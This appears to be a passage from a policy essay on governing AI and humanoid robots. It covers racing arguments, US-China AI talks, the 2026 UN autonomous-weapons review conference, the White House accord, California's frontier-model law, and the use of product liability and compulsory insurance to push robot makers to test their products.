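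The third part of Abiri's argument applies best to robots. He expects deregulation to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, biological weapons easier to develop after that, and very advanced AI harder to control in the long term. If every country drops its safeguards to keep up with the others, all of them become more vulnerable, which is what his title refers to. The Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots is a small example. A country that dropped security checks to help its robot makers could fill its shops and homes with machines an enemy could take over. Skipping a fall test on a shop robot would bring no comparable gain in security.

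Abiri's first point is less convincing for superintelligence. Some people think the first country to develop it could dominate the world. If so, a lead of even a few months might be enough. Rendall and colleagues give different reasons not to race: the country that starts the race may lose it, fear of falling behind could lead to war, and the winner may be unable to control the AI. They argue that the United States should make AI safer both on its own and with other countries, and do not think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence.

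Governments have little economic reason to hurry humanoid robots into shops. A company that sells one six months early gains customers, and its country gains some jobs and tax revenue. A government can weigh these ordinary economic benefits against injuries, as it does for cars or medicines.

### Where the United States, China and the EU stand

The American government presents AI as a race that it is winning. President Trump wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). After meeting President Xi in September 2026, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and led China by a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

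But the same government voted for the UN's technical rules on driverless vehicles and barred most new foreign-made robots from its market. It seems to object more to international bodies having power over American companies than to governments having power over products.

China wants an international body, preferably in Shanghai. In November 2025 Xi said that a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation could set rules and make AI a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn. Neither goal would require China to admit foreign inspectors. China also actively helps write international technical standards, which Stokel-Walker suggests may become the main arena for competing approaches while treaties are hard to negotiate. By helping to write these standards, China can make sure that its own companies are able to meet them.

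The EU has gone furthest with binding law, and it alone has ratified the Council of Europe's convention on AI. But it also worries about falling behind. In April 2025 the European Commission published a plan for Europe to become "a global leader in Artificial Intelligence" that emphasised competitiveness, as Abiri notes. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules and removed most AI in machinery from their direct scope. It still supports binding rules, but now gives more weight to their cost to companies.

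Tomas Lamanauskas, a senior official at the International Telecommunication Union, said in July 2026 that binding global frameworks for AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. That would leave "national frameworks applied globally", according to Stokel-Walker. The EU's Machinery Regulation is an example, because it applies to every machine sold in the Union. But about two weeks before Lamanauskas spoke, the United States, China and the EU had all voted for the driverless vehicle rules, so governments may be able to agree on narrow technical rules even when they cannot agree on a general framework for AI.

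### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

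In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for evaluating advanced AI models before release. He did not say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). The plans are the closest the US and Chinese governments have come to discussing premature release, though they do not cover robots.

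Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start "without a human being involved", The Straits Times reports. Neither government has explained how this would work, Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

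The incident channel's value will depend on its details. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks what counts as an incident and who will be at each end of the line. Suppose a faulty update makes hundreds of Chinese-built humanoids in American shops move violently at the same moment. The American government already suspects that foreign governments could control such robots remotely, so it might mistake the fault for an attack. A quick, believable explanation from Beijing could ease that fear, but only if the channel covered robots and the Chinese official could get the facts from the maker.

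The dialogue sets no binding rules for companies. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running attempt to agree on a binding rule for robots concerns weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. It may be a drone, a ship or a ground vehicle, and it need not use AI. A remotely operated drone does not count if a person decides on targets and force.

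Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In December 2016 its members agreed to begin formal discussions, and 19 countries had already called for a ban.

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries wrote an open letter to the UN. They included Elon Musk, Mustafa Suleyman of Google's DeepMind, and founders of Universal Robots in Denmark and Aldebaran in France, according to Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017). The organisers called for a ban on killer robots, but the letter ends with a less specific plea to the UN "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". The letter was the first joint position such companies had taken on the issue. Few of them sold weapons, so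 a ban would probably have cost most of them little.

Robot makers have also tried to set limits themselves. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, Unitree and three other companies pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Such a pledge does not bind buyers. In 2024 Chinese state television showed soldiers training with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked like one of Unitree's, and Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

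The talks repeatedly failed to produce a treaty. A review conference in 2021 ended without agreement after opposition from Russia and the United States, according to Amnesty International UK. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to reach a binding agreement by 2026. As that deadline approached, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text but left open whether it would be binding.

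The next review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. The table shows the main positions, mostly as reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*.

| Government | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Objected to the agenda, blocked formal negotiations all week and kept out observers, including the EU |
| United States | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
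| United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel | Resisted binding rules, according to two EU diplomats |
| France | Wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts |
| Germany | Supported an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules |

Nearly 100 countries supported binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. But the convention requires consensus, so one country can block a decision. Diplomats got around Russia's veto by continuing the talks informally. In the final hours, some supporters of binding rules softened their demands because they feared leaving with nothing.

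On 21 November, the negotiators announced a compromise. Countries will "elaborate" an instrument, and experts will report back in 2028, but nobody has promised that it will be binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could be seen positively or negatively. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

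### Why weapons are a harder case

The voting rule explains part of the failure. A single country can stop an agreement under the weapons convention, but not a regulation under the 1958 vehicle agreement. The UN General Assembly also decides by vote, and in 2025 its disarmament committee approved a resolution on military AI by 166 votes to 5, as Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. But General Assembly resolutions do not bind states.

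Governments also have more to lose from caution in war than in trade. Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" over military AI, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. An army that limits its weapons might lose a war to an enemy that does not. Supporters of autonomous weapons say machines could also react faster than people, make fewer mistakes and keep soldiers out of danger.

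Countries that want a treaty can make one without the others, as they did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided after Russia invaded Ukraine that the ban put them at a disadvantage, and all five had left by early 2026. Requiring fall tests for shop robots does not expose a country to invasion, so a country has much less reason to abandon that rule when a rival ignores it.

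Commercial robots are also easier to inspect than military ones. An inspector can buy a humanoid and drop it on a test dummy, but no army will lend out its newest drone. Even an inspector who had the drone might not be able to tell whether a person had to approve each strike, because a software update could remove that step.

The debates over autonomous weapons and commercial robots also concern different questions. The Red Cross considers it morally unacceptable to let an algorithm decide who dies, and its legal adviser Georgia Hinds says better technology cannot fix that, according to WUWM's *Killer robots*. Few people object in principle to a robot carrying boxes in a shop, so governments only have to agree on how safe it must be, which leaves more room for compromise.

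Military and commercial robots are not completely separate. Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot was on display at a defence exhibition in Poland in September 2026. A government that hopes to use such machines in war may resist any rule that lets foreigners examine their software. A treaty on commercial robots would probably have to exempt military versions, as the Council of Europe's convention exempts national defence.

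### The White House accord and state laws

Some governments and companies prefer remedies that need no treaty. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, the Associated Press reported.

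The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke it would risk bad publicity, and might face a case from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, if it had misled customers about its safety practices. No company outside the United States signed the accord, nor did any specialist humanoid maker.

American states can impose legal duties on AI companies. Illinois has passed an audit law, and a 2025 California law requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety procedures, including how they use outside assessors, and to report serious incidents to the state. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

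The California law covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The robot company in the three-country example used about 2.6 × 10²³, nearly 400 times less, so the law would not apply to it. The federal government also opposes state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

### Liability and insurance

Product liability applies to robots of any size, however their makers trained the software. It can cost much more than a fine. In August 2025 a jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 crash in which a car using its driver-assistance system killed a 22-year-old woman. The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had been reaching for his phone. Tesla said it would appeal. The award was more than a hundred times what Cruise paid in fines over its crash reports.

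A lawsuit can force a company to hand over test records that no outsider has seen, but only after someone has been hurt. An American victim may also be unable to sue a foreign maker, as happened to Robert Nicastro.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small company could pay for the injuries it caused. The European Parliament suggested it for robots in 2017. Britain already has a version for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the maker.

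Insurance encourages testing only if the insurer can tell a well-tested robot from a poorly tested one. Suppose the insurer in the two-maker example covers all 200 in damage. A robot with short testing has a 20% chance of an accident, so a well-informed insurer would charge at least 40 to cover it and almost nothing to cover a fully tested one. The higher premium would outweigh the 30 in extra sales that a company gains by cutting tests when its rival is careful. An insurer that could not see the difference would charge both companies the same. A company that cut its tests would then keep the full 30, instead of the 18 it would gain without insurance, so it would have even more reason to cut them.

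Insurers would need the same test records as an expert committee, as well as claims data, which hardly exist for humanoid robots. Some may refuse to insure them. In late 2025 W. R. Berkley and other American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from certain business policies.

| Alternative | Who is bound | Who checks | What a breach costs | Would it reach a foreign robot maker? |
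|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies | External auditors | Mainly bad publicity | No |
| California's law | Developers of very large AI models | State officials | Up to $1 million per violation | Only if it trains such a model and does business in California |
| Product liability | Makers and, in the EU, importers | Courts, after an injury | Compensation, sometimes punitive damages | Usually in the EU, less reliably in the United States |
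| Compulsory insurance | Makers or owners, depending on the law | Insurers | Higher premiums, or no permission to sell or use the robot | Yes, if robots need insurance before sale or use |

Compulsory insurance could reach foreign makers because a country can require it for every robot used on its territory. A shop would then have to insure its humanoid robot before switching it on, and a maker that refused to show insurers its test results would lose customers. Since 2012 the EU has similarly required large ships calling at its ports to carry insurance for damage to others, whatever flag they fly.
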